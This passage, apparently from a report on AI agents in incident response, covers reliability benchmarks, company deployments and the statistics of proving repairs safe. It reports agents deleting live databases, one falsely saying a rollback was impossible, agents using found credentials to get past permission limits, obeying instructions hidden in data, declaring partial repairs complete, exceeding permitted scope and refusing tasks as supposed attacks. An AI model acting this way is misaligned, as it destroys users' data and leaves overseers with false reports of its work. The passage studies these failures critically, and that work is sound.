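| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6 / 62.6 | 75.6 / 76.3 | 60.7 / 53.7 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 70.0 / 59.3 | 63.7 / 61.9 | 53.3 / 45.9 |
| Stratus | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 / 51.5 | 78.5 / 61.1 | 54.8 / 39.6 |
| Stratus | Kimi K2.5 | 40.4 / 38.1 | 40.4 / 41.9 | 27.4 / 26.7 |

The agents worked fast. Their average time to mitigation ranged from about 6 to 22 minutes, even counting runs that hit the time limit as the full 30 minutes.

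The disturbances made every agent worse at diagnosis. Agents tended to fixate on the first plausible anomaly, as human engineers can, and that anomaly was sometimes one of the disturbances. In several runs, an agent found evidence of the real fault but set it aside because it was unrelated to the anomaly the agent was investigating.

The averages also hide how much worse the agents did on kinds of fault that earlier tests left out. Clark and colleagues took 34 of their problems from those tests and wrote 43 similar ones. The other 13 involve new kinds of fault, including failing hardware, operating system faults and metastable failures. On a quiet system, Claude Code both diagnosed the fault correctly and mitigated it in 60.8% of runs on the 34 borrowed problems, but in 28.2% of runs on the 13 with new kinds of fault. The rate fell from 57.8% to 15.4% for Codex, and from 63.7% to 17.9% for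 Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Each agent had only 39 runs (three on each of 13 problems), so the exact percentages mean little. Claude Code did better on these problems with the disturbances (19 successes) than without them (11), which is hard to explain except by chance. The drop itself is more believable because three agents showed it.

In one of the new problems, a disk intermittently failed to return data. Stratus and Claude Code each tried the problem three times. Every time, they blamed the application's error handling and did not propose checking the disk's own error records.

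The other is a retry storm. The researchers set a hotel-booking application to give up on a request after 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times, sent it 3,000 requests a second, and then briefly starved it of processor time. By the formula given earlier, the load could reach 3,000 × (1 + 30), or 93,000 attempts a second. Agents reliably found the application settings. But in the metastable problems, no agent identified both the settings and the resource shortage that made them dangerous. One Codex run found the shortage, then dismissed the settings as a side effect of it.

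Agents restored service in 22% to 62% of cases after a wrong diagnosis, compared with 68% to 89% after a correct one. Some recognised a familiar symptom and applied the usual remedy despite the wrong diagnosis. Others saw that their first attempt had failed, reconsidered and tried again. Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Engineers also work this way, but it is safe only if the failed attempts do no harm.

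Newer models have since solved a reduced set of these problems, SREGym-Lite. Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues at Cognition (2026) reported in October, in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, that the company's agent had diagnosed and fixed all 17 faults in the set with either OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Cognition ran the evaluation itself, but a rival agent, CloudThinker, also scored 100% with GPT-6 Astra on the public leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 5 had scored 45.1% with Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% with Codex. Some of the improvement may come from the agents rather than the models, because the best score for each model often came from a different agent.

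Progress has been fast, and the May figures are clearly out of date for ordinary faults. But even if the 17 faults are a fair sample of faults in general, 17 successes out of 17 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 80%. Rachleff and colleagues don't claim that the sample is fair. They describe the tests as "contained systems" and say that in production, with its old software and enormous telemetry volumes, agents still stop at the first plausible cause until an engineer tells them to dig deeper.

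### From a correct diagnosis to a valid action

It's possible to know which service has failed, and roughly why, without knowing what to do about it. In July 2026, Qi, Luan and colleagues measured this gap in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* with a test called R2Act. They caused 302 failures in an online shop and recorded the telemetry. A model then had to name the faulty service and the type of fault, and choose an operation and a target for it.

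Five Chinese models, given reference material by a retrieval system, named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. The models were from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families, but the results don't specify versions. Even when a model got both the service and the fault type right, it chose an invalid action in 39.5% (GLM) to 62.0% (MiniMax) of cases.

In one incident, for example, the researchers made the shop's cart service receive errors whenever it looked up another service through DNS. The incident's record contains 43,847 log entries from 12 services. The correct diagnosis is a DNS fault affecting the cart service, and the valid action is to repair DNS for that service. Restarting the cart service would not fix the problem, because the new copy would make the same lookups and get the same errors. But a restart looks reasonable and would help with many other faults.

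When diagnosing such incidents, all five models named the right service at least 88% of the time, but none proposed a valid action in any of the 96 DNS incidents.

Five different models scored zero, which is some reason to suspect the marking, and there are signs that it was strict. Qi and colleagues found that many of Qwen's plans for DNS faults left out the dependency that needed repair. Across all fault types, 68% of the five models' invalid plans used the wrong operation. Another 30% had a plausible operation but were incomplete or badly formed, and an engineer reading one of these might well have known what to do.

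About four-fifths of the invalid actions that GLM, the best model, chose after a correct diagnosis were for DNS faults. Outside the DNS incidents, its plans were valid in about 88% of cases.

Part of the gap comes from how the test defines a diagnosis. A label such as "DNS fault, cart service" doesn't identify which DNS entry is wrong, and a diagnosis that included the entry would almost determine the repair. Qi and colleagues checked this by feeding the correct service and fault type into a fixed table of remedies, such as adding copies when the processor is overloaded. The table produced valid actions in 59.9% of incidents, compared with 60.3% for GLM. These labels therefore give only limited information about the remedy, and the models added little to it.

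Qi and colleagues also ran Qwen's plans on a live copy of the shop. All 146 plans that the marking scheme had accepted restored service. Because they counted a recovery only if the scheme had accepted the plan, the exercise confirms that the accepted plans work but does not show that the rejected ones fail. The models also had only one try, so an agent that restarted the cart service, saw the errors continue and then turned to DNS would fail this test but might pass SREGym.

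### Knowing when a repair is finished

An agent that chooses the right action can still stop too early or later spoil its own work. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test designed to catch both mistakes. It has 20 tasks on three applications: an open-source shop, an open-source program for running a business, and a workplace chat service with 45 component services that the researchers wrote themselves. Agents have an hour and narrow permissions, which are closer to what a cautious company might allow than the broad access in SREGym.

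After the agent has declared that it is finished, the checker applies two sets of tests, and the agent must pass both:

- The outcome tests send fresh traffic for three minutes and measure how many requests succeed and how quickly. The results must fall within limits taken from the healthy system.
- The safety tests restart the affected service, or set off the original trigger again, to see whether the repair lasts. They also check that the agent changed only what the task allowed and that protected data are intact.

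Someone who empties a queue to make an alarm stop would fail the safety tests, because the queue held users' work.

Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials, testing ten models at every available level of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest setting, passed 64.3% of the time. Averaged over all settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its trials, Claude Opus 5.5 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 44%, while Grok 4.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 each passed 26%. The order of the top two models is uncertain because there were only 20 tasks, with three trials per task at each setting.

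The agents took their first correct action quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. They carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 966 of those (59%) passed.

Of the 672 failed trials, 340 failed only the outcome tests. In these, the agent made the right repair but declared itself finished before the system had recovered. Suppose a fault has left 60,000 jobs in a queue. The repaired service completes 1,000 jobs a second while 700 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 300 a second and takes 200 seconds to clear. If the agent stops as soon as it corrects the setting, the service is still slow throughout the three-minute test. In most of the 340 trials, waiting would not have been enough, because the fault had also left damage, such as duplicate records, that somebody had to clean up.

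Another 329 trials failed a safety test, often because the agent kept changing things it had already fixed. In 38 trials, it corrected a service's limit on database connections, then raised it above the permitted maximum. In 145, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time.

If all 340 outcome-only failures had passed, the experiment's overall pass rate would have risen from 35% to 46%. This is a generous estimate of what better verification could achieve, because noticing the remaining damage is easier than repairing it.

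Fu and colleagues also found that agents that declared the repair complete within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72% of the time, while those that took ten minutes or more passed 19%. They conclude that agents should verify the repair under load and then leave it alone. The advice is sensible, but the figures don't prove that delay causes failure. An agent whose repair has only partly worked will see remaining problems and keep working, so the long delays may partly reflect difficult recoveries.

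The evidence is clearer for tasks with several faults. In 595 trials, agents made only part of the necessary repair, yet in 549 of them they declared the job complete. Only 15 of the 595 passed. The agents could check the service's measurements at any time, but they often stopped once the alarm cleared.

More reasoning effort did little to change this. Across the eight models with five settings, the average pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the cost of a trial rose 2.3 times. Fu and colleagues give an interval for this 4.6-point gain that runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so a useful improvement remains possible. They argue that extra reasoning helps an agent think about the fault, but many of the failures came after the agent had found it. Muse Spark 1.3 was an exception, rising from 23% at its lowest setting to 42% at its highest.

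The agents' failures would need different remedies. The two GPT-6 models often ran out of time, while several others more often changed settings outside the permitted scope. Some models occasionally refused the task because they mistook it for a cyberattack. Fu and colleagues counted a refusal as a failure after three retries.

The researchers aimed their tasks at known weaknesses of leading models, and 13 of the 20 tasks use the same chat application, so these pass rates aren't estimates of how often an agent would succeed at a real company.

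### Many faults at once

In the tests described so far, agents start with a failure and know they must fix it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, September 2026) instead has the agent look after an application for an hour and a half. About sixty faults arrive during the first hour, with an average of six active at a time and a peak of eleven. The mix of faults follows the causes Ghosh and colleagues counted at Microsoft. The agent sees only a growing list of alerts and must work out which ones belong together.

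The scoring gives partial credit. For each fault, let *a* be 1 if the agent groups its alerts correctly into an incident, *b* be 1 if it names the responsible service and the faulty file or setting, and *c* be 1 if it repairs the fault in time. Otherwise each is 0. Let *d* be 1 if the agent ever attempts a forbidden action, such as deleting the whole test environment. Then:

score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

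Because of the products in the formula, an agent gets no credit for a later stage unless it has passed the earlier ones. In a run with four faults, an agent might repair the first after grouping and locating it (1 point), group and locate the second (2/3), only group the third (1/3) and miss the fourth (0). The average is 2/4, so the score is 50. One attempt at a forbidden action would cut it to 25.

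The best of the ten methods scored 41.3. It combined Kimi K2.5 with Keep, an open-source program that groups alerts by fixed rules. A script that used no language model and matched each type of alert to a standard action came second with 33.5. Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna scored 20.4, and Claude Code scored 14.3.

Most of this credit was for grouping and locating. One method scored more than 25 while repairing no faults and giving hardly any correct locations. The script repaired the most faults, at only 2.4%. Only the method with Keep took any faults through all three stages, one with Kimi K2.5 and two with GPT-5.6 Luna.

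Two features of the test explain much of this, and the first is its time limits. The test removes each fault after 4 to 12 minutes, and a repair counts only if the agent completes it before then. The agent also works in bursts of at most 110 seconds, one starting every two minutes, and carries only its saved notes from one burst to the next. In one run Claude Code located a bad software release, tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the test's safety rules blocked, and then ordered the right rollback two minutes before the test removed the fault, which was too late for the repair to count. Real failures seldom disappear after ten minutes, and a human engineer who had to stop work every 110 seconds would probably do badly too.

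The second limitation is the choice of models. Tian and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna and kept the cost below $8 a run. Kimi K2.5 was the weakest model in the SREGym tests, and nobody has published an SRE-Marathon score for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The low repair rate is therefore weak evidence of what the best agents of late 2026 could do.

A simple agent with Kimi K2.5 also did worse in runs with more faults. It handled 16.7% of faults from start to finish in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test. Tian and colleagues note that the shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason.

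Unlike the other tests, SRE-Marathon also measures whether users would have been better off without the agent. For each application, the researchers ran the same schedule of faults with nobody responding and counted the slow and failed requests. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods made matters worse by 24% to 51%. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four reduced the harm by 6% to 23%. Each figure averages only three runs, so some of the difference may be luck. But an operator deciding whether to let an agent act needs this comparison more than a success rate, because an agent that repairs some failures and worsens others could make the service less available overall.

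### Agents and database administrators

The only direct comparison with people is DBA-Bench, published in July 2026, in which human administrators and automated methods tried to repair the same failures on live databases running PostgreSQL, a widely used database program. Fu and colleagues report that the administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated method 17.9%. They list 106 PostgreSQL tasks, so those rates would correspond to 99 and 19 repairs.

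That gap is very large, and on 106 tasks it can't be chance. But it comes from a single test, and Fu and colleagues don't say which model the best automated method used. Scores on SREGym-Lite rose from about half to 100% within months, so a figure from July may already be too low. It would also help to know how well the administrators knew these databases and how much time they had.

*DiagDBench* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, November 2026), a newer database test, includes later models but has no human score. It describes 454 test cases on PostgreSQL and MySQL. In each case, the agent receives a user's complaint and the set of queries that has become slow or started to fail. It can take up to 20 steps, then submits a repair script and a report.

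The repair counts for 70% of the score and the report for 30%. If the user's queries fail or take at least eight times as long as they did before the fault, the repair scores zero. Otherwise, for queries that are no faster than before, the formula is:

repair score = 80 − 10 × (*r* − 1)

where *r* is the time the queries take after the repair divided by the time they took before the fault. If they used to take 60 seconds and now take 90, *r* is 1.5 and the repair scores 75. An agent earns more than 80 only by making the database faster than it was originally. Someone who restored normal service exactly and wrote a perfect report would therefore get 86 out of 100.

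The best agent, a simple one using GPT-6 Astra, scored 56.24. Codex with the same model scored 52.44, and the next best model, Qwen3.8 Max, scored 44.92. D-Bot, a specialised system that writes a diagnosis without trying repairs, scored only 20.09 on the PostgreSQL cases, even using GPT-6 Astra. A second program had to turn D-Bot's report into a repair script and could not test the result.

These scores probably understate how well agents would do on an average database problem. Zhao and colleagues gave thousands of candidate cases to an agent running o3, an older OpenAI model, and picked the 600 on which it left the database in the worst state. A human administrator then reviewed those cases and helped correct them.

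GPT-6 Astra's most common shortfall resembles the one in Incident-Arena. Of the cases where it did not restore at least roughly normal speed, 56% were partial recoveries, in which the queries worked again but remained noticeably slow. In these cases, the agent had removed the main cause but had not checked for others.

In one case, a long transaction was blocking other users while several programs repeatedly sent heavy updates. GPT-6 Astra disconnected the offending sessions, then spent several steps disconnecting the new ones that replaced them. The administrator objected that disconnecting active sessions could destroy work in progress. According to the administrator, a more experienced person would have arranged a pause with the people who owned that work, traced the updates to the program sending them and slowed it down, and then checked the database's settings for whatever was still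 causing delays.

Two of these criticisms concern technical skill, and a better agent could address them. But even a better agent could not have arranged a pause with the owners of the work, because the test provided a database and 20 steps but nobody to ask.

### Failures that nobody can inject

Researchers can only inject faults they have thought of, and they need to know what a correct repair looks like to write the checker. Incident-Arena includes a solution shown to work for every task, and SRE-Marathon accepts a fault only after the application has failed as intended and then recovered. These are good rules for a fair test, but they exclude failures that nobody yet understands. Before August 2023, for example, no tester could have given an agent the flight plan that stopped the NATS processor that month.

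Researchers can rebuild real incidents as tests. Zhao and colleagues based some of their cases on 1,086 records of requests to database administrators from the summer of 2026. But they first discarded records with too little detail to identify the type of problem, which probably removed some of the most puzzling ones. They could also only imitate the effects of wider problems, such as a production network failure. Famous outages are less reliable as tests because a model may have been trained on the published explanation.

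Researchers can also surprise an agent by combining known faults. SREGym has 47 kinds of fault that can be applied to various services, giving 3,623 possible single faults and more than 6.5 million possible pairs. Testing agents on a random sample of pairs could show how well they handle combinations that nobody has examined in advance, and would resemble Perrow's accidents more closely than most current tests do. Each fault would still be familiar, though, and the agents did worst in SREGym when the problem lay in a kind of interaction they had failed to consider.

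The test applications are also small and unusually well monitored. The largest have fewer than 50 services, whereas NATS has about 270 systems. Their telemetry is complete and in standard formats, and agents can access everything they need. Passing every test therefore shows that an agent can solve problems when it has the evidence, but in many of the real incidents described earlier, the decisive evidence was in another team's measurements or a supplier's knowledge of its own product.

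These results do not show that agents would do worse than people on a failure new to both. Apart from DBA-Bench, the tests compare agents only with one another or with simple scripts, so a pass rate of 64.3% could be better or worse than an engineer would achieve. An engineer who had never seen the chat application, had narrow permissions and knew nothing about the checks might also stop too early or change the wrong setting.

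The missing comparison with human engineers would take a modest amount of time. Each engineer could attempt a task only once, because they would remember the answer, so repeating Incident-Arena's three trials of 20 one-hour tasks would take three engineers up to 20 hours each, plus the time to learn the applications. On-call engineers normally work on systems they know, so a fair trial would include one group with weeks of experience of the application and another that was as new to it as the agents.

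## What companies report from using AI agents on call

Most tests of AI operations agents don't compare them with engineers who know the system. Companies that run the agents on real incidents could make that comparison, but few have published one. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 published systems built on language models. Fourteen only gave advice, six could also choose what evidence to collect, and two could change a running service. The audit found no controlled comparison on a live service for either of those two, so nobody knows whether they shorten real outages.

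The audit excluded marketing claims. Companies' own accounts describe agents with much more authority, but most of these companies also sell the agent or the model behind it.

### Investigating

Alex Palcuie, who helps keep Anthropic's Claude models running, now often asks Claude about a failure before he opens his own graphs. But in his 2026 conference talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, he says that it can't. He points out that if a model could do the job, Anthropic might not need to hire so many engineers for it.

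Palcuie calls Claude "superhuman" at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning errors, and he asked Claude to look. Claude traced the errors to code that handles images, then found that the failing requests each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending them. Claude searched for similar accounts, found roughly 4,000, most of which had never sent a request, and concluded that this was fraud. Without Claude, Palcuie would have reported a bug to the team that owned the code and would not have contacted the fraud team that night.

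Claude is much worse at telling causes from effects. A model server keeps a cache of intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. If the cache is lost, the servers must redo that work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. Each time, Claude attributed the doubling to a surge in demand and recommended more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. He found that a written instruction fixes this mistake, but Claude then confuses cause and correlation somewhere else.

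These are one engineer's stories, and models have improved since. But his employer sells Claude, so he had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. The agents in SREGym also made similar mistakes.

Google tested a program that gives the on-call engineer one likely cause of an incident and steps to check it. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, reports that these suggestions cut the average time to mitigation by 10% in a randomised comparison. Google doesn't give the number of incidents. If their durations vary as much as those in Rutkowski's data, distinguishing a 10% improvement from chance would take roughly 15,000 incidents in each group.

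Google reports a larger reduction, about 44%, from dashboards that an AI system assembles for each incident. That figure covers only "supported incidents". The dashboards draw on more than a hundred diagnostic programs that product teams wrote for their own services, probably for the failures they understood best.

Meta achieved something similar largely without language models. *DrP* (Somani, Talwar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which engineers write their investigation steps as code. When an alert fires, the code queries the telemetry, runs the equivalent checks for any service that might be responsible, and attaches the results to the alert. After five years, more than 300 teams were using it for 50,000 analyses a day. Meta credits it with reducing the average time to resolve incidents by 20%, and by over 80% for some teams. An AI agent's advantage over unaided engineers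 may therefore come partly from automating queries that an ordinary program could run.

### Proposing a fix

Another Anthropic team lets Claude respond first when the company's system for building and testing code fails. Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer's account that also promotes the product, describes a case in which 44 tests had stopped running. Claude found that somebody had switched on a new feature that morning and said it would be safe to switch it off. A colleague did so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed the error rate was back to normal.

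More often, Claude writes a code change for the on-call engineer to review and install. It posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Anthropic doesn't report how often that analysis is right or how long engineers used to take. Failures in this system mainly delay Anthropic's own programmers, so a mistake does less harm than it would in a service that customers use.

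Approval protects a system only if the person approving can recognise a bad proposal. Palcuie thinks a new colleague would immediately believe Claude's explanation of the lost cache, and would presumably approve the extra servers too. Thoughtworks, a consultancy that builds operations agents, raised the question of whether reviewers still checked the answers or simply approved them once agents began responding first to low-risk requests.

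### Acting within limits

Google's AI Operator, which investigates alerts and chooses a mitigation, needs a person's approval for critical operations but acts alone on minor incidents. It can't change anything directly. A separate control program does a dry run of each action, checks for conflicts with other work, and leaves the decision to an engineer when conditions look risky. Engineers can also pause every agent at once. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how many it resolved.

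Microsoft's cloud network has a more gradual system. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, explains how agents earn authority separately for each category of incident:

1. The agent suggests an action, and a person carries it out.
2. The agent acts after a person approves.
3. The agent acts alone, and a person reviews the action afterwards.
4. The agent handles approved categories without a person.

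To move up, an agent needs a sustained record of successful repairs with few needless actions, rollbacks and human overrides. The system automatically demotes an agent in any category where it fails too often.

Malik reports that the agents resolve over 90% of "well-understood" failures without human help, in minutes instead of hours. He says they act needlessly in under 5% of cases and that none of those actions has affected customers. But he gives no incident counts and doesn't say what share of failures are well understood. If 400 of a network's 1,000 monthly incidents were well understood and the agents resolved 360 of them, they would have resolved 90% of the well-understood incidents but 36% of the total. The agents follow procedures derived from watching engineers resolve earlier incidents, and Malik says novel failures still need human experts.

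Microsoft also sells a more general product, Azure SRE Agent, which it uses on its own services. Microsoft's published figures for the time saved are hard to reconcile. In March 2026 it said the agent had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and was saving over 20,000 engineering hours a month. In April, *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (AbdulAziz, 2026) gave the same number of incidents but put the saving at more than 50,000 hours over nine months, or about 5,600 a month. Rapid growth could explain part of the difference.

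AbdulAziz also reports that one team, Azure App Service, cut its average time to mitigation from 40.5 hours to three minutes. Engineers rarely let a serious outage run for 40 hours, so the old average probably includes minor problems that waited in a queue. The three-minute figure may not cover the same mix of problems. One Microsoft engineer praised the agent for handling quota requests, which are routine administration.

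Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) reports that by August the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents and resolved "up to 50%" of them without human involvement. Even if the agent did resolve 750,000 incidents, that count gives a quota request the same weight as a worldwide email outage.

### Taking the first page

The newest products respond to alerts and call an engineer only when necessary. Two sellers have published figures. Rachleff and colleagues report customers' results for Cognition's Devin Oncall. In November, ResolveAI announced a model, SRE-1, and an agent, Primary On-call.

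| Seller's figure | Compared with | What else a buyer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Devin handles 50% of incidents at AngelList from start to finish | No comparison | How serious those incidents were |
| Devin finds 3.5 times as many correct root causes at AngelList | AngelList's earlier AI tool | How engineers did on the same incidents |
| SRE-1 passes 38.8% of runs on 49 difficult cases | 6.9% before training | How engineers did on the same cases |
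| ResolveAI's full system solves about twice as many of 178 alerts | General coding agents | Which models those agents used |
| Primary On-call handles up to 80% of pages without a person | No comparison | How many alerts it closed wrongly |

The AngelList comparison is less impressive than it looks. If both tools handled the same incidents, the old one was right at most 29% of the time, because the new one can't have been right more than 100% of the time.

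ResolveAI's figures also depend heavily on which incidents it counted. It claims "up to 95%" accuracy in finding root causes for customers, but its own model, SRE-1, passed 38.8% of runs on difficult cases. Five SRE-1 investigations combined matched the strongest general model the company tested, at lower cost. The savings may matter to a buyer with many alerts, but the result doesn't show that either model is accurate enough to work alone.

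Closing an alert also doesn't always mean restoring service, because many alerts need no action. Suppose a team gets 1,000 pages, 20 of which report serious failures, and an agent closes 800 pages with 99% accuracy. The eight it closes wrongly could all be among the 20 serious failures. ResolveAI keeps the paging system's own timeout as a backstop, which helps if the agent stops responding but not if it closes the wrong alert.

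The best way to find such mistakes is to run the agent alongside the engineers and compare their decisions. ResolveAI offers this, and Salesforce tried it. A Salesforce engineer said that in the first few weeks the agent had closed more than 70% of alerts "with high accuracy", which was enough for the team to have it respond to alerts first. Neither company said how many times the agent and the engineers disagreed, which is the result other operators most need.

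Reducto, a Devin customer, reports that Devin detected a worrying pattern across several alerts and opened an incident well before the company's main alarms fired. Its technology chief said that engineers mostly don't get paged any more. RV Tech, a joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, says it uses Devin to collect logs and sort customers' reports about vehicles, and that engineers review Devin's analysis. Both uses are helpful, but only Reducto's comes close to self-repair.

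Thoughtworks uses the strongest language of these companies. In late 2024 it began using agents that suggested answers to human operators, and by early 2026 its agents could plan a fix, test it and close the ticket. In September 2026 it decided to move the sorting of requests to small, cheap models that only classify and decide. It calls the result "no-human operations", but its procedure still ends with either an automatic repair or an escalation to a person. It says the main remaining risk is deciding when to escalate, and it gives no figures for how often the repairs work.

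### When the agent causes the failure

The well-documented cases of serious damage involve agents doing development or maintenance. They had the kind of access that an on-call agent would need to make repairs. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, recount three:

- In July 2025 an agent from Replit deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. It told the owner that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked.
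- In February 2026 an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club relied on an out-of-date record of what was running. It deleted the live database along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon restored the data a day later from a copy that its support staff held.
- In April 2026 an agent at PocketOS ran into a problem with its credentials during a task on a test system. It found a more powerful access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups. The hosting provider had other backups, and later added a delay before deletions take effect.

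In all three cases, the data survived because the agent couldn't reach every copy.

Kaya and colleagues then tested what limits the damage, first by running 22 typical mistakes as scripts on four databases, with no AI model involved. When they had set up the minimum backup each vendor recommends, they recovered every protected record the mistakes had destroyed.

They also gave six small AI models ordinary tasks with hidden dangers, on nine kinds of database. Some tasks resembled on-call work. In one, the disk was 95% full and the agent had to free space immediately. In another, a nightly report kept failing because of a few bad orders, and an agent might delete those orders to make the report run.

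With default settings and no extra backup, the rate of permanent loss varied by database and model. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and none of its 432 trials ended in permanent loss of protected records. The rate was 15% on MySQL and SQLite, although the researchers had cleared a MySQL log that might have helped recover the records. Across models, the rate ranged from 3.0% to 16.8%. In more than half of the trials with losses, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders, which it mistook for clutter.

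Tighter permissions prevented only some of the data loss. They stopped agents from deleting whole tables on most of the databases, but agents still needed to delete individual records to do their work. The restrictions eliminated losses of original records on two databases but made almost no difference on four others, where between a third and just over half of the losses occurred because agents obeyed an instruction the researchers had hidden in the data. On-call agents read logs and customer messages, and outsiders can influence what both contain.

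Some agents also got around the restrictions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent used an administrator's password it had found in a table, usually after the database refused a request. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of its actions, mostly because it ran out of turns. An engineer called in afterwards would first have to work out what the agent had done.

The models were far smaller than those behind commercial agents, and the researchers devised many of these analyses after seeing the first results, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how a leading agent would perform. The scripted tests, which don't depend on the model, support keeping tested backups where the agent can't reach them. Backups protect data better than they protect availability, though, and DataTalks.Club had to wait a day to recover its database.

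### Diagnosis without incident management

In Surfing Complexity's *Lots of AI SRE, no AI incident management* (2026), Hochstein argues that the available products diagnose and mitigate failures but don't coordinate the people and programs working on them. Any single investigator, human or AI, will sometimes fixate on a wrong idea. A company has to recover from every incident, so it will eventually need several investigators who each know what the others have found, tried and ruled out.

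An agent can summarise all this when someone asks, but the summary soon goes out of date. A good incident manager also notices when a colleague is lost or two people are about to make conflicting changes, and steps in. In February 2026 Hochstein knew of no product designed to do this.

Sellers have since addressed parts of the objection. Devin Oncall has a second agent that checks the first one's reasoning for errors such as mistaking correlation for causation. This is a sensible response to the weakness Palcuie described, but Zhao and colleagues warn that agents with the same information can fail in the same way, much as Knight and Leveson's programs did. A second copy of the same model is therefore a weak substitute for a colleague who knows a different part of the system.

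Other tools handle some of the communication. Google's AI Operator passes its whole investigation to the engineer it calls. Anthropic has an agent that regularly posts the state of the company's build system, so that programmers don't have to interrupt the people repairing it. Palcuie thinks summaries for the next shift are the easiest benefit to get. None of these tasks requires the agent to judge who needs help.

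NeuBird AI makes the most direct claim to manage incidents. At an Amazon conference in December 2026, it introduced Incident Command, which replaces the incident commander with an agent that calls on people when it needs their judgement. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview with the company's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, who described a customer with 900 people in one chat channel for sorting incidents. He also described engineers who spent conference calls trying to prove their own systems weren't to blame.

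Ramakrishnan's answer is mainly to have the agent find the root cause quickly, so that fewer people have to meet. This would reduce the need for coordination whenever the agent is right. Hochstein is concerned about incidents where the agent is wrong and engineers join late, find that it has already changed the system, and have to agree on a new explanation. Ramakrishnan gave no results for such cases.

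## Proving self-repair safe, and the rules for returning equipment to service

Companies that run AI operations agents publish success rates but very little about how often the agents make matters worse. An operator needs to know roughly how often a program does harm before letting it repair a live system alone.

The simplest way to put an upper bound on the rate of harmful repairs is to count consecutive repairs that do no harm. If each repair does harm with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* repairs in a row all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", an operator who has seen *n* representative repairs without harm can be 95% confident that the true rate of harm is below about 3/*n*.

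Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 repairs are harmful therefore takes about 3,000 harmless repairs. An organisation with twelve serious incidents a year would need 250 years. A single harmful repair would raise the number needed to about 4,750 repairs, or nearly 400 years.

A cloud company with 1,000 incidents a month could collect 3,000 in three months, but most would be minor. If 1% were serious, 30 harmless repairs of those incidents would show only that the program does harm in fewer than about 10% of such cases. The count also applies to only one version of the program, so a company that gives its agent a new model every three months is, strictly, testing a new program each time.

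An operator might reasonably accept a program that hasn't been shown to do harm less than once in 1,000 repairs, because nobody has shown this of engineers either. In the accounts that Sruthi and colleagues collected, 2.6% of the changes that engineers made to live systems while still unsure of the cause did harm. About 115 harmless repairs would put a program's rate below that. The comparison is rough, because the engineers' figure counts single changes and is probably too low.

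### What simulated incidents add

Simulated incidents can be run without waiting for real ones. If each takes half an hour, 3,000 of them take 1,500 hours on one test system, or 15 hours on a hundred copies running in parallel. To apply the result to real incidents, the operator has to assume that the simulator produces the same mix of faults as real life, that the test system reacts to a repair as the live system would, and that the checker detects every kind of harm.

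The first assumption matters most. Suppose that 2% of real incidents are of a kind nobody thought to simulate. After 3,000 harmless simulations, the rate of harm in the other 98% is below 0.1%, but the program could do harm in all of the remaining 2%. So the operator can claim only that the overall rate is below about 2.1%. Even a million more simulations could not bring that limit below 2%. In the SREGym tests, agents did far worse on new kinds of fault than on familiar ones, so it would be unwise to assume that the missing 2% resemble the rest.

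### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Some systems need much lower failure rates than 1 in 1,000. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight-control program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Engineers testing ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years to see one failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait about 114 years. They would also need more than one failure to estimate the failure rate well.

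Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways around the problem. The first is to use a "reliability growth model", which fits a line to the falling failure rate as engineers remove bugs and extrapolates from it. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after engineers removed its first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. The fitted line predicted that the program would meet the one-in-a-billion target after they removed 23 bugs. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing.

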